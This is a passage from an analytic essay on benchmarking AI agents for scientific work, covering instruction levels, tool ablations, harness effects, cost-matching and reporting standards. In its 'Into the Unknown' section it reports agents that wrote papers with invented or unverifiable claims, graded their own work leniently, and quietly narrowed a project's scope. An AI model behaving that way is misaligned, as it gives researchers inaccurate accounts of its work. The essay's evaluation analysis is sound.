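| GPT-5.6 Sol (xhigh) | 62.75 | 42.96 | 40.86 | 40.74 |
| GLM-5.3 | 63.05 | 35.45 | 33.09 | 35.01 |
| Average of all 18 | 50.91 | 29.10 | 26.62 | 26.99 |

Removing the detailed procedure lowers scores by 21.8 points on average, and removing the method as well lowers them by only another 2.5. The distractions make almost no difference. Zhou and colleagues conclude that agents have more trouble turning a method into a working procedure than choosing one.

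The levels don't separate the two skills cleanly, though that conclusion may still be right. In the pattern project, B2 removes the governing equation as well as the instructions for solving it. It also gives the coefficients neutral names, so the agent has to work out which number belongs to which term. Recovering an equation from data is itself a scientific problem, so at least in this project, part of the drop in performance comes from missing scientific information. The small drop from B2 to B3 is also hard to interpret, because the name of a method helps little if the agent can't carry it out.

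Naming the method also increased the agents' token use, which was 4.35 million per project at B1, 6.91 million at B2 and about 5.4 million at B3. Zhou and colleagues suggest that a named method ties the agent to one approach but leaves it to reconstruct all the details.

The stage-by-stage calculation doesn't apply to ASI-Bench, because it gives partial credit. A score of 50 could mean that an agent completed half of every project or all of half the projects. The difference matters because an agent can complete most of a task without finishing it. In an update on AstaBench, the non-profit research institute Ai2 (2026) reports that one model often completed 60–70% of the required steps and still failed to finish the task.

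### What a good score with instructions predicts

An agent that does well at B1 usually does well at B3 too. Across the 18 combinations, the correlation between the two scores is about 0.94. The B1 score is therefore a good guide to an agent's rank without instructions, but it overstates how much of the work the agent can do without them, since the average score at B3 is only 52% of the average at B1.

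Agents that score about the same when given the full procedure can also differ without it. GLM-5.3 and GPT-5.6 Sol at its lower setting are within 0.3 points of each other at B1, but Sol leads by almost 8 points at B3. Both agents' scores are averages of three runs, and the spread between runs is much smaller than the B3 gap. Claude Opus 5 is half a point ahead of Sol's ultra setting at B1 but 11 points behind at B3, although Opus 5 ran only once.

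A benchmark can also provide instructions on request, as a colleague often would. *PersonaScienceBench* (2026) gives the agent the B3 version of a project and a simulated researcher who knows the B2 guidance and can offer it as advice. The result can't count as a B3 score, because the agent no longer works alone. B2 guidance raised scores by only 2.5 points on average for the agents that Zhou and colleagues tested, so a similar agent might gain little from the advice even if it asked for all the guidance.

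### Guidance that may not help

Taking away guidance doesn't always lower the score. *SWE-bench Science* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 119 scientific software repair tasks from 98 code repositories in 20 fields. In one task, the agent has to make a program treat two descriptions of the same crystal consistently, because both should have the same energy. A repair succeeds only if it passes every hidden test.

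Xu and colleagues ran two models with and without scientific guidance on the 91 tasks where they could separate it from the rest of the material. The version without guidance omits scientific principles, expected properties, diagnoses and suggested repairs, but keeps the code, the visible tests and any definitions needed to understand the task. The table shows how many of the 91 tasks each model solved.

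| Model | With guidance | Without guidance | Both times | Only with | Only without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 29 (31.87%) | 33 (36.26%) | 21 | 8 | 12 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 21 (23.08%) | 15 (16.48%) | 12 | 9 | 3 |

GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better without guidance, and the weaker DeepSeek model did worse. Xu and colleagues suggest that weaker models may rely more on outside guidance. They also found signs in Sol's runs that a supplied explanation can lead an agent to settle on a cause too early.

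Neither difference is large enough to be convincing. If guidance made no difference, chance would produce a split at least as uneven as Sol's 12 to 8 about half the time, and one at least as uneven as DeepSeek's 9 to 3 about 15% of the time. Sol's average score on the hidden tests was slightly higher with guidance (74.1% vs. 73.2%). The guidance may have helped Sol get closer on some tasks without increasing the number of complete repairs.

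The task-by-task results also show how the stage calculation can go wrong. DeepSeek solved 21 tasks with guidance and solved only 12 of those, or 57%, without it. Dividing its totals gives a higher figure, 15 / 21 = 0.71, because without guidance it also solved three tasks that it had failed with guidance. Ordinary variation between runs probably accounts for some of these changes. When evaluators publish results for each task, as Xu and colleagues do, readers can check how many successes carried over.

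Differences between tasks can easily hide the effect of help. SWE-bench Science has 52 tasks that start from a known defect and 49 in which the agent sees a puzzling result and has to find the cause. All eight agents in the main test solved a larger share of the second group, even though not knowing the cause would seem to make a task harder. Claude Opus 5, the best overall at 47.9%, solved 65.3% of the tasks with an unknown cause and 38.5% of those with a known defect. This is weak evidence about how much knowing the defect helps, because the two groups contain different problems.

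The visible tests are another form of help. Opus 5 scored 96.6% on them but passed every hidden test on only about half of the tasks. An agent can use visible tests to correct its work as it goes, but a researcher writing new software often has no tests for the cases that matter.

### Blocking recall

A model may still remember information that has been removed from its prompt. An agent that receives only the data in the pattern project, for example, might recognise the type of pattern from published work. DiscoveryWorld, which Ai2 released in 2024, is set on an invented planet to try to prevent this. In one task, the agent has to discover what is making the colonists ill, and in another, the formula that governs a quantum reactor. The invented facts aren't in any textbook, so the agent has to run experiments, often over hundreds of actions.

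DiscoveryWorld has 120 tasks, which are variations on eight topics at three difficulty levels. The variations change the data, the solution and the layout of the environment, so an agent can't reuse an answer from an earlier run. The benchmark also scores whether the agent followed a scientific process and understood what it found, which helps distinguish a discovery from a lucky guess.

Ai2's *Evaluating agents for scientific discovery* (2026) reports that some of the best systems complete about 20% of the tasks at the two higher levels, while scientists with advanced degrees solve about 70%. The article is from April, but the results seem to be older, because Peter Jansen, who led the development of DiscoveryWorld, refers in it to how the best systems did "a year ago". The 20% is therefore not a reliable measure of current agents. On ScienceWorld, Ai2's simpler test of school experiments,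 scores rose from below 10% in 2022 to the low 80s by early 2025.

Invented settings such as Planet X take away knowledge that a working scientist would normally use, so an agent could do poorly there and still be useful in a field it knows well. A high score in an invented setting would be stronger evidence of general skill at investigation than a high score on familiar material, because the agent could rely less on recall.

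### When little more than the goal is left

Some benchmarks offer only a difficult version of each task. BixBench3 still prescribes the methods, but the agent must build the whole analysis. Its best score has risen slightly, from GPT 5.6 Sol's 0.48 to 0.523 for Gemini 4 Argon in October 2026, according to Edison Scientific.

Terminal-Bench's science edition also uses whole workflows and tests the analyses, simulations or proofs that the agent produces. Its team accepted 70 of 920 proposed tasks. At the release in August, Claude Opus 5 led with 30.0%, ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol with 22.4% and GLM-5.3 with 8.1%. GPT-6 Astra has since reached 68.1%.

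These scores also help show how far success with instructions carries over. GLM-5.3's score was 87% of Claude Opus 5's at B1 and 81% at B3, but only 27% on Terminal-Bench-Science. Both models ran in the same harness, Claude Code, on both benchmarks. The tasks differ, and Terminal-Bench-Science gives no credit for a partly finished workflow, which can turn a modest difference in reliability into a large difference in score. But a scientist who wants a finished result would also give no credit for partial work, and the similar scores at B1 would mislead them.

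*Into the Unknown*, in which agents write follow-ups to published papers, comes closest to independent research but still gives the agent a lot of help. According to Lee and colleagues, the agent receives the original paper with its code and data, a research direction from one of its authors, and the full criteria for success. In about half of the 15 projects, the agent has to decide which experiments would answer the question. It has internet access and no time limit, and the harness can restart it up to five times to review and improve its work. The 135 papers took an average of 14 hours each.

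None of the papers met every condition. GPT-6 Astra passed the integrity check for invented or unverifiable claims on 11 of its 15 papers, GPT-5.6 Sol on 6 and Claude Opus 5.5 on 4. All 90 papers from the other six agents failed it. GPT-6 Astra was also the grader, so its lead may partly reflect a preference for its own way of working. The check is also strict, since a paper fails it by failing a single item.

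Lee and colleagues trace many of the failures to agents that checked their own work too leniently, rarely went back after a poor start, or reduced the project's scope without saying so. A benchmark that supplies the procedure gives an agent fewer chances to do this, because someone else has decided what the work should include. In LABBench2, a misread figure is marked wrong, but open research has no answer key, and a paper that describes experiments nobody ran can look finished. A high score at the easier levels therefore supports using an agent for work that a scientist has planned and can check, but is weak evidence that the agent can plan and check the work itself.

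## What must be held fixed for a fair comparison with and without tools?

Switching off an agent's tools, like removing its instructions, can change other things at the same time. Ideally, the two runs would differ only in whether the model can use the tools. Usually, the run with tools also has a different prompt, more turns, a bigger budget, more chances to fix mistakes and more information about the task, any of which can change the score.

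### What else changes when the tools go on

In SciAgentBench, a model without tools writes a single chain of reasoning and a final answer. A model with tools writes a plan and then has up to 50 rounds of tool calls, during which it can correct its mistakes. GPT-5 scored 9 points higher with tools, but that difference reflects the combined effect of the tools, the plan, and the extra rounds. To find out how much the extra rounds contribute, Shen and colleagues would need another condition, in which the model has no tools but can reread and revise its work over the same number of rounds.

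The tools also give the model information before it calls any of them. The agent sees only the tools relevant to its task (53 of 1,780 in the ligand example), each with a description. A function for three-dimensional molecular properties hints at how to solve the problem, and the model without tools gets no such hint. The gain from tools would probably be smaller if the agent had to search the full toolbox.

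SciAgentBench's Python interpreter might by itself account for much of GPT-5's 9-point gain. A run with only the interpreter would show how much the scientific tools add.

Even the set of tasks can differ between the two runs. Shen and colleagues left out tasks on which a model still gave no response after repeated reruns, and calculated each success rate from the rest. They describe these cases as few, but Qwen3-VL-235B-Instruct seems to have had 17 of them among the benchmark's 37 materials science tasks when it ran with tools. It scored 5.0%, which is only possible with 37 tasks or fewer if it solved 1 out of 20. Without tools, it scored 18.9%, or 7 out of 37. Counting the 17 missing tasks as failures would lower its score with tools to 2.7%. An agent that never finishes has failed from the user's point of view, so leaving such runs out tends to overstate the benefit of tools.

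### Four steps from plain reasoning to real tools

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Are Tools All We Need?*, separate some of these changes by adding the parts of tool use one at a time. They test each model in four conditions:

1. With plain reasoning, the model works through the problem in writing and answers.
2. With a tool-style prompt, it follows the format of a tool-using agent but has no tools.
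3. With placeholder tools, it can make calls but gets nothing useful back.
4. With real tools, the calls work.

If A₁ to A₄ are the accuracies in these conditions, then

A₄ − A₁ = (A₂ − A₁) + (A₃ − A₂) + (A₄ − A₃).

The three brackets are the effects of the prompt format, the calling procedure and getting real results. They always add up to the total difference because A₂ and A₃ cancel.

The main test uses 500 school arithmetic problems from GSM8K, and the only tool is a calculator. Each problem appears in its original form and in four versions with distractors, which are extra sentences that fit the topic but don't help to solve it. One problem asks how many hair clips Natalia sold, for example, and a distractor mentions clips that somebody else sold. GPT-4.1-mini's results were:

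- 86.76 − 90.72 = −3.96 points from the prompt format
- 48.84 − 86.76 = −37.92 points from the calling procedure
- 76.60 − 48.84 = +27.76 points from real results
- −3.96 − 37.92 + 27.76 = −14.12 points in total.

A simple comparison would show only that the model scored 14 points lower with a calculator. The chain shows a large loss when the model starts making calls and a smaller recovery when the calculator works.

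Zhang and colleagues ran the same chain on two other models and on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several passages. The HotpotQA tools search and read the passages, compare values and do arithmetic.

| Test and model | Plain reasoning | Tool-style prompt | Placeholder tools | Real tools | Total difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Qwen3-4B | 85.44% | 84.84% | 30.64% | 52.08% | −33.36 |
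| GSM8K, Qwen3-32B | 91.40% | 78.56% | 50.92% | 75.76% | −15.64 |
| GSM8K, GPT-4.1-mini | 90.72% | 86.76% | 48.84% | 76.60% | −14.12 |
| HotpotQA, Qwen3-4B | 74.79% | 70.92% | 56.69% | 72.32% | −2.47 |
| HotpotQA, Qwen3-32B | 84.15% | 83.98% | 82.07% | 83.03% | −1.12 |
| HotpotQA, GPT-4.1-mini | 87.06% | 85.66% | 84.87% | 86.44% | −0.62 |

All three models did best with plain reasoning on both tests. The loss from tools was large in arithmetic and small in reading.

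### Where the errors come from

Two further conditions help locate the errors. Zhang and colleagues call them oracles because each supplies something known to be correct. In one, the calculator returns the correct final answer whatever the model enters. In the other, the calculator works normally, but the problem has no distractors.

Compared with real tools, a calculator that supplied the final answer raised Qwen3-4B's score on GSM8K by 37 points and Qwen3-32B's by 18. Removing the distractors raised them by only 0.4 and 4 points. Wrong or unfinished calculations therefore lowered these models' scores far more than irrelevant text did. GPT-4.1-mini gained less than 6 points from this calculator, and its score of 82.24% was still below the 90.72% it got without tools. A model that calls the calculator for an intermediate result may keep calculating with the final answer it gets back, so the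 calculator can also cause errors.

Zhang and colleagues also ask whether the calculator helped the model solve problems it couldn't solve alone. They take the attempts that succeeded with real tools but failed with the placeholder, and calculate the share that plain reasoning also got right, called the overlap ratio. For GPT-4.1-mini on GSM8K, the ratio was 744 / 780, or 95.4%, so plain reasoning failed on only 36 of them. On HotpotQA, it was 32 / 57, or 56.1%, so the tools more often supplied something the model lacked, although this ratio covers far fewer attempts.

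The overlap ratio depends on the placeholder, though. If the placeholder causes errors on easy problems, the calculation includes many attempts that plain reasoning would get right. Comparing plain reasoning directly with real tools avoids this. Of GPT-4.1-mini's 2,500 attempts at GSM8K problems, about 408 were right only without the calculator and 55 only with it. These counts are calculated from the two accuracies and the share of errors common to both conditions.

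### How far the four-step results carry over

The placeholder step probably exaggerates how much making tool calls lowers the score. The calculator prompt instructs the model to use the calculator for all arithmetic and "do NOT compute in your head". If the placeholder runs used the same prompt, as the design suggests, a model could get the right answer only by disobeying it. The 37.92-point loss would then include the effect of relying on a broken calculator, which doesn't occur when the calculator works. The 27.76-point gain would also be too large, since part of it would come from replacing the broken calculator with a working one. The total of −14.12 isn't affected, because the placeholder score cancels out.

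HotpotQA fits this explanation fairly well, because the passages are already in the prompt and a model can still read them when the search tool returns nothing. GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B lost less than 2 points at the placeholder step, but Qwen3-4B lost 14.

The prompts also differ in whether the working comes before the answer, which has little to do with tools. The plain-reasoning prompt makes the model write out its calculation first, while the calculator prompt asks for the answer and then a brief explanation. A language model writes from beginning to end, so an explanation that comes after the answer can't improve it. GPT-4.1-mini made only 1.45 calculator calls per problem on average, and its most common error was to stop before completing the calculation. The calculator might have done less harm if its prompt had asked for the working first.

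Distracting text explains little of the accuracy lost with the calculator, although Zhang and colleagues present their study as a test of tool use with such text. On the original problems, GPT-4.1-mini scored 93.2% without the calculator and 75.4% with it. This drop of almost 18 points is larger than the model's average drop over all five versions of the problems. Both Qwen models also lost more on the original problems than on average.

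The three models date from 2025, and none was among the strongest even then. They could already solve 85% to 91% of the arithmetic problems without help, so a calculator could not help much. A model with more training in tool use might lose much less, and a chemistry database could supply facts that a model could not derive by reasoning. The four-step method is useful for scientific benchmarks, but the size of the losses on GSM8K is weak evidence of how large they would be on those benchmarks.

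Zhang and colleagues also show that the accuracy loss from tools depends on the harness. They trained a small classifier that steps in when the model tries to finish and requires another calculator step if the answer looks premature. Together with prompts to check the reasoning, this raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy with the calculator from 50.64% to 74.88% on problems the classifier hadn't trained on. With the same model and calculator, the measured loss shrank from 32 percentage points to less than 8.

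### How much the harness matters

*SciWorkBench* includes four models that each ran in two harnesses, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Neither was consistently better.

| Model | Codex | Claude Code | Claude Code's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 32.85 | 46.97 | +14.12 |
| Kimi K3 | 40.82 | 47.42 | +6.60 |
| Seed2.1 Pro | 37.63 | 32.04 | −5.59 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 37.59 | 22.12 | −15.47 |

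On average, the two harnesses differ by less than 0.1 points, because the positive and negative differences cancel out. The average hides an interaction, which means that the effect of the harness depends on the model. *MedicalHarness* (2026) gives a way to measure this. It splits the variation in scores into parts due to the model, the harness, their interaction and repeated runs, and then calculates

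harness share = (harness variation + interaction) / total variation.

For the eight scores in the table, the harness share is about 53%, and almost all of it is interaction. The true share may be lower, because the table gives only one score for each pairing, so any variation between runs counts as interaction.

Reruns can show how much of a difference between harnesses is chance. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, tested seven models in three harnesses on coding tasks and repeated many of the runs unchanged. On the 45 hardest tasks, changing the harness and repeating the run each typically altered the outcome of 13% of the tasks. On a set of 445 tasks, they could rule out a difference of more than 5 points in 8 of 12 comparisons.

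Some pairings of model and harness did show a real effect. Qwen3.8-27B scored 8 to 9 points lower in the OpenCode harness than in the other two. The lower scores were associated with responses that hit the length limit, which OpenCode doesn't let the model continue. An evaluator who tested this model with tools in OpenCode and without tools in a plain chat would therefore underestimate the benefit of the tools.

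Liu and Han's results also suggest that the number of tools matters less than what they let the model do. One of their harnesses, mini-SWE-agent, gives the model only a command line, while another, Claude Code, adds dedicated tools for searching and editing files. Their average scores across four models on the larger set differed by 0.2 points. A model can already search and edit files from a command line, so the dedicated tools make this more convenient more than they add new abilities.

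Other studies differ on how large harness effects are. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites some of the largest, including a coding test on which Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in a harness built for coding and 34% in a general-purpose one. In *InfoOrgBench* (2026), which tests how well agents organise scattered information, the scores of seven of the nine models varied by at most 2.3 points between harnesses, while the models' average scores spanned 27 points.

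Part of the disagreement comes from averaging. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) reports that the choice of model matters about five times as much as the choice of harness across many benchmarks. The calculation gives each harness one effect for all models, so opposite effects on different models would cancel out, as they do in SciWorkBench. Small samples also contribute. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), GPT-4o's success rate changed by 27 percentage points between harnesses, but that was 4 tasks out of 15, and results varied by about 2 tasks between runs by chance.

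Stronger models may also depend less on the harness. In InfoOrgBench, the two models that varied most between harnesses, Claude Haiku 4.5 and MAI-Code-1.1-Flash, were clearly the weakest on one of the three types of task. *Harness-Bench* (2026) ran ten models in seven harnesses and found mixed evidence. Models with higher average scores varied less between harnesses on one measure of success (a correlation of −0.73), but not on the share of tasks with full marks (+0.16).

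### How AstaBench controls tools, papers and cost

AstaBench addresses these issues by supplying standard tools with its more than 2,400 research problems. Its literature search tool can hide papers published after a chosen date. In the paper-finding task, for example, agents see nothing from June 2025 or later. Agents tested a year apart therefore search the same literature, and new papers can't change the correct answer or reveal it. For tasks that need code, every agent can use the same kind of Python notebook.

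Developers can still enter agents that use custom tools, but the leaderboard labels these agents. Bragg and colleagues distinguish agents that use only the standard tools, agents that reach the same papers or computing environment through their own interface, and agents with fully custom tools.

The leaderboard also shows the average cost per problem. Bragg and colleagues calculate it from the recorded model use and a fixed price list, so a price cut doesn't make a later agent look more efficient. They include the discounts providers give for recently processed text.

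AstaBench shows how much results with tools depend on the harness. It doesn't directly measure the gain from tools, because all the agents it compares have them. The next table gives GPT-5's score and cost per problem in two general-purpose harnesses. ReAct makes one tool call at a time, and Smolagents Coder works by writing code.

| Tasks | ReAct | Smolagents Coder |
|---|---|---|
| Running experiments from research code (SUPER-Expert) | 41.1% ($0.59) | 3.6% ($0.08) |
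| Reproducing published results (CORE-Bench-Hard) | 45.9% ($0.44) | 13.5% ($0.19) |
| Data science coding (DS-1000) | 78.0% ($0.02) | 75.7% ($0.02) |
| Whole research projects (E2E-Bench) | 30.0% ($0.40) | 62.8% ($0.21) |
| Harder research projects (E2E-Bench-Hard) | 42.1% ($0.58) | 30.3% ($0.23) |
| All of AstaBench | 44.0% ($0.31) | 37.5% ($0.13) |

Bragg and colleagues suggest that OpenAI may have tuned GPT-5 for ReAct-style work. That would fit most of the results but not those on E2E-Bench, where GPT-5 scored twice as high in Smolagents Coder as in ReAct, at half the cost. Of the eight models that ran in both harnesses, five had a higher overall score in ReAct and three in Smolagents Coder.

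Ai2's own agent, Asta v0, which uses a harness designed for science, scored 53.0% at $3.40 per problem. That is 9 points more than GPT-5 scored in ReAct, at 11 times the cost. Newer models have since closed that gap without a special harness. In Ai2's *AstaBench update* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 scored 58.0% in ReAct at $3.54 per problem, and GPT-5.5 scored 52.9% at $1.61.

The wording of the instructions can affect results even when the tools stay the same. In October 2025, Bragg and colleagues reworded two paper-search tasks to match the scoring rules more closely. General-purpose agents improved on one task and had mixed results on the other, and their costs roughly doubled on both. If evaluators reword only the with-tools prompt, they will count the effect of clearer instructions as part of the gain from tools.

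### Comparing at equal cost

A model can often score higher just by spending more, for example by answering each question several times and choosing the most common answer. Suppose it answers correctly 60% of the time, independently on each attempt. The probability that at least three of five attempts are right is

10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.68.

If a model scores 68% with tools at five times the cost of one attempt without them, and voting over five attempts without tools also scores 68%, the tools add nothing at equal cost. Repeated attempts aren't independent, and voting can't help with a question that the model always gets wrong, so an evaluator has to run the attempts to find out how much they add.

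*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) ran 9 models on 9 benchmarks through one evaluation system, and higher reasoning effort lowered accuracy in most of the comparisons. A larger reasoning budget could therefore raise or lower the score of a run without tools.

The evaluator also has to choose what to match, such as tokens or cost. Equal token counts don't mean equal costs, because models differ in price and the text a model reads usually costs less than what it writes. In the BixBench3 results from Edison Scientific, Claude Fable 5.1 wrote 164,000 tokens per task and cost $65, while Claude Opus 5.5 wrote 225,000 and cost $42. Their scores were almost the same, at 0.515 and 0.502.

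Multi-turn runs are expensive because the harness usually sends the whole conversation back to the model at every step. If each of n steps adds k tokens, the model processes about k × n(n + 1) / 2 tokens in total. Twenty steps of 1,000 tokens produce a conversation of 20,000 tokens, but the model processes 210,000. A single chain of reasoning with the same final length doesn't have this overhead. Providers' discounts for repeated text reduce the difference in price but don't remove it.

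Harnesses also differ in what they send to the model. Liu and Han found that the most expensive harness cost less than 10% more than the cheapest for some models, but 3 to 4 times as much for another. Evaluators can address this by setting the same spending limit for every condition, as *Mingbird* (2026) does in a study of harnesses for small models run on a user's own computer. In a tool comparison, the model without tools could use its budget for longer reasoning or more attempts.

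A single spending limit can still favour one side. If it is low, tool descriptions and results may use up most of the money before the agent makes much progress. If it is high, the model without tools may not benefit from the extra money. Testing at several limits shows where the benefit of the tools begins to outweigh their cost.

### Which comparison answers which question

No single set of conditions is fair for every purpose. Some differences between the runs are part of using tools. For example, an agent needs a second turn to read a tool's result. Whether the run without tools should also get a second turn depends on what the evaluator wants to know.

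| Question | What to run | What to hold fixed |
|---|---|---|
| What can the model do unaided? | The model without tools or network access, with its best prompt and plenty of room to reason | Tasks and grading |
| What does a tool add at equal cost? | The same model with and without the tool | Tasks, grading, harness, instructions, number of turns and spending |
| What can the best available system do? | The best combination of model, harness, tools and budget that the evaluator can find | Tasks and grading |

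Different comparisons can give very different results for the same model. GPT-4.1-mini scores 90.72% on the GSM8K problems without tools. With the tool-style prompt, adding a calculator lowers its score by about 10 points, from 86.76% to 76.60%, although Zhang and colleagues didn't match the costs. The best available system still scores at least 90.72%, because users can leave the calculator out.

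Someone deciding whether to pay for a chemistry database needs the equal-cost comparison. The developers' scores on Humanity's Last Exam are closer to the best-system comparison, because Anthropic's run with tools also let the model work longer.

Safety evaluators usually need to know what the best available system can do, such as whether a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a dangerous pathogen. An attacker can try several harnesses, add tools and pay for many attempts. A success shows that the system has the ability, but a failure may show only that the evaluator chose a poor set-up. On SUPER-Expert, GPT-5 scored 41.1% in ReAct but 3.6% in Smolagents Coder. An evaluator who tested it only in Smolagents Coder might have concluded that it could hardly run research code at all.

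Underestimating a dangerous ability is also usually worse than overestimating it, because the developer may then release the model without adequate safeguards. To support a claim that a model can't do something, evaluators should try several harnesses, raise the budget until the score stops improving, and read the logs of failed runs. Kapoor and colleagues found a major bug in one harness by reading logs, after they had spent a lot of money on the tests.

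The equal-cost comparison is still useful in safety work. A developer deciding whether to restrict access to a database of laboratory methods needs to know what the database adds to the model's other resources. If the model does just as well with ordinary web search, restricting the database would achieve little.

### What to run and report

A report on what tools add should include at least these runs:

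- the model without tools, with a prompt written for that purpose
- the model without tools in the same harness as the with-tools run, with the same limits on turns and spending
- the model with tools
- an unchanged repeat of each run, to show how much the scores vary by chance.

A run with placeholder tools is useful for finding out why tools hurt performance. The prompt in that run should allow the model to work without the tools, so that a broken tool doesn't force it to fail.

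The report should also give the settings that readers need to interpret the scores:

- The exact model version, provider, test date and reasoning setting. Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers replace a model without changing its name.
- The full prompts, including the order in which the model has to give its reasoning and its answer.
- The tools on offer, what they return, whether the agent can reach the internet and how recent the searchable material is.
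- The limits on turns, tokens and time, and how many runs hit them.
- The average tokens and money spent per task in each condition, with the date of the prices.
- The grading rule and the version of any model that does the grading. Providers withdrew two of AstaBench's grading models, and one of the replacements was noticeably stricter, so Ai2 had to rescore earlier agents.
- The result for each task in each condition, with failures to respond marked as such. Readers can then count how many tasks the model solved only with tools and how many only without them.

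## How much do tools help on scientific tasks, and does the help grow with difficulty?

On two benchmarks that report paired scores for many models, the average score was four or five percentage points higher with tools. On SciAgentBench, 19 models, mostly from 2025, averaged 23.3% without tools and 28.3% with them. On SEE, a newer set of questions about experimental images, 11 models averaged 44.8% without tools and 49.0% with them. Individual models ranged from a slight loss to a gain of 13.5 points. In both benchmarks, the runs with and without tools also differed in other ways, which may account for some of the gain.

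### Nineteen models on SciAgentBench

The table shows success rates for eight of the models that Shen and colleagues tested.

| Model | Without tools | With tools | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4% | 35.9% | +13.5 |
| Grok 4.1 | 30.4% | 40.3% | +9.9 |
| GPT-5 | 32.3% | 41.3% | +9.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.8% | 32.6% | +7.8 |
| o4-mini | 27.8% | 31.1% | +3.3 |
| GPT-4o | 17.1% | 18.7% | +1.6 |
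| Gemini 2.5 Pro (thinking) | 28.9% | 28.8% | −0.1 |
| Pixtral 12B | 7.8% | 7.2% | −0.6 |

Claude Sonnet 4 ranks 14th of the 19 models without tools but third with them, so anyone choosing a model for an agent by its score without tools would not have chosen it.

In thinking mode, Gemini 2.5 Pro writes out much more reasoning before it answers. This raised its score without tools by 4 points and lowered its score with tools by about the same amount, so the gain from tools disappeared. Of the two Qwen models that ran in both modes, the larger gained more from tools in thinking mode (3.6 points, against 0.9 outside it) and the smaller gained slightly less (3.5 against 4.6), so their results don't support the idea that long reasoning can substitute for tools.

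Training on tool use makes a clearer difference. Shen and colleagues trained two small models on 11,074 worked examples of scientific tool use. The smaller model's gain from tools rose from 2.7 to 7.8 points, because its score with tools rose from 19.7% to 25.2% while its score without them barely changed, from 17.0% to 17.4%. The larger model improved both with and without tools, and its gain rose from 5.0 to 6.8 points. When they trained the larger model on everyday tools instead, such as calendars and file operations, its score with scientific tools fell by 4.9 points. A small gain may therefore mean only that a model has had little training with that kind of tool.

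The gain also varies by subject. The next table lists the gains Shen and colleagues report, which can differ by 0.1 from gains calculated from the rounded scores.

| Subject | Tasks | Without tools | With tools | Average gain | Models that did worse with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 109 | 29.2% | 31.6% | +2.5 | 7 of 19 |
| Materials science | 37 | 15.3% | 19.0% | +3.7 | 4 of 19 |
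| Chemistry | 81 | 23.7% | 30.8% | +7.0 | 0 of 19 |
| Life sciences | 32 | 11.7% | 20.1% | +8.4 | 2 of 19 |

Shen and colleagues attribute the large gain in life sciences to the many tasks that need a database query or a specialised computation, which a model can't replace with reasoning. In physics, a model can often write out the calculation itself. The explanation is reasonable, but the life sciences gain of 8.4 points was measured on only 32 tasks, so it amounts to fewer than three extra tasks per model. All 19 models attempted the same 32 tasks, so averaging over models doesn't remove the effect of which tasks happened to be in the set.

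### Which biology tasks benefit

*LABBench2* compares models with and without web search and code execution across many types of biology task. Tools helped a great deal with questions about a particular research paper, patent or clinical trial, where the model has to find and read one document. They also helped a great deal with DNA sequence tasks, probably because the model could run code on the sequences. Different models' scores on these tasks also moved closer together. Among the sequence tasks, some calculations benefited most, such as finding the share of G and C letters in a sequence or the rate of an enzyme reaction.

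Tools also raised scores on questions about supplementary files, the extra material that journals publish alongside a paper. But these scores stayed well below those on questions about the papers themselves. *LABBench2* suggests that the variety of file types causes the gap, since the answer may be in a PDF, a spreadsheet or a figure.

Questions about specialised databases remained among the hardest in the benchmark even with tools. They cover 43 data sources, and the model has to find the right record among several with similar names and know which field holds the answer. Web search can lead a model to the database, but the model still has to query it. The low scores were obtained with general web search and code, and a tool built for the specific database might help much more.

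### When tools are necessary, convenient or irrelevant

These differences are easier to understand if we separate three kinds of task:

- A tool is **necessary** if the model nearly always fails without it and often succeeds with it. Searching for an obscure clinical trial is usually an example.
- A tool is **convenient** if the model can succeed either way, and the tool only saves work or prevents an occasional slip. A calculator for a unit conversion is an example.
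- A tool is **irrelevant** if it doesn't change the outcome, because the task needs nothing that the tool provides or because the model fails for some other reason. Web search won't help a model that misunderstands the question.

The same task can belong to different groups for different models. A long multiplication without a calculator may be impossible for a small model but only slow for a large one.

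Nearly all of the gain usually comes from tasks where a tool is necessary. In a hypothetical benchmark of 100 tasks, a tool is necessary on 20, and the model solves none of these without it and 12 with it. The tool is convenient on another 50, and the model solves 45 without it and 46 with it. On the other 30 the tool is irrelevant, and the model solves 9 either way. The total rises from 54 to 67, and 12 of the 13 extra points come from the tasks where the tool is necessary. If the tool were necessary on only 5 tasks and convenient on 65, the same model with the same tools would gain only about 4 points.

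A benchmark's average gain from tools therefore depends partly on its mix of tasks. On SciAgentBench, the gains in physics and life sciences could differ because the tasks differ, even if the models used the tools equally well in both.

Evaluators have to compare results task by task to find out which group a task belongs to. *PHREEQC-MCQ-200* (2026) does this for agents that use PHREEQC, a program that simulates the chemistry of water. It sorts each agent's answers into those it kept, gained or lost compared with its own run without tools. The simulator may have been necessary for the gained answers, although a model can also get a question right the second time by luck.

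*With Tools or Because of Tools?* takes the tasks that an agent solved with tools and checks how many the agent, or a model that reasons only in text, also solves without them. Tools gave no consistent advantage in accuracy. Many tool calls confirmed something the model had already worked out, contributed nothing, or helped on tasks it could have solved anyway. The tools were mostly convenient or irrelevant on these tests, but the tests involve interpreting images and aren't specifically scientific, so the proportions could be quite different for an agent with a chemistry database.

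### The strongest models gain least on SEE

*Science Edge Evaluation* (SEE; Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests newer models than SciAgentBench and has many more questions. Its 1,116 questions come from chemistry, biology and materials science and include experimental evidence such as spectra, gels and microscope pictures. In the runs with tools, models could search the web and run code, for example to enlarge part of an image or measure a peak, except for Gemini 4 Argon, which could only search. None of the models had scientific databases or simulators.

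The table's last column gives the share of each model's errors without tools that Han and colleagues classify as faulty inference, which includes incoherent reasoning and conclusions that go beyond the data. Most of the other errors come from misreading an image or trusting familiar knowledge over what the image shows.

| Model | Without tools | With tools | Gain | Errors from faulty inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
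| Qwen3.8 Flash | 36.6% | 45.5% | +8.9 | 36% |
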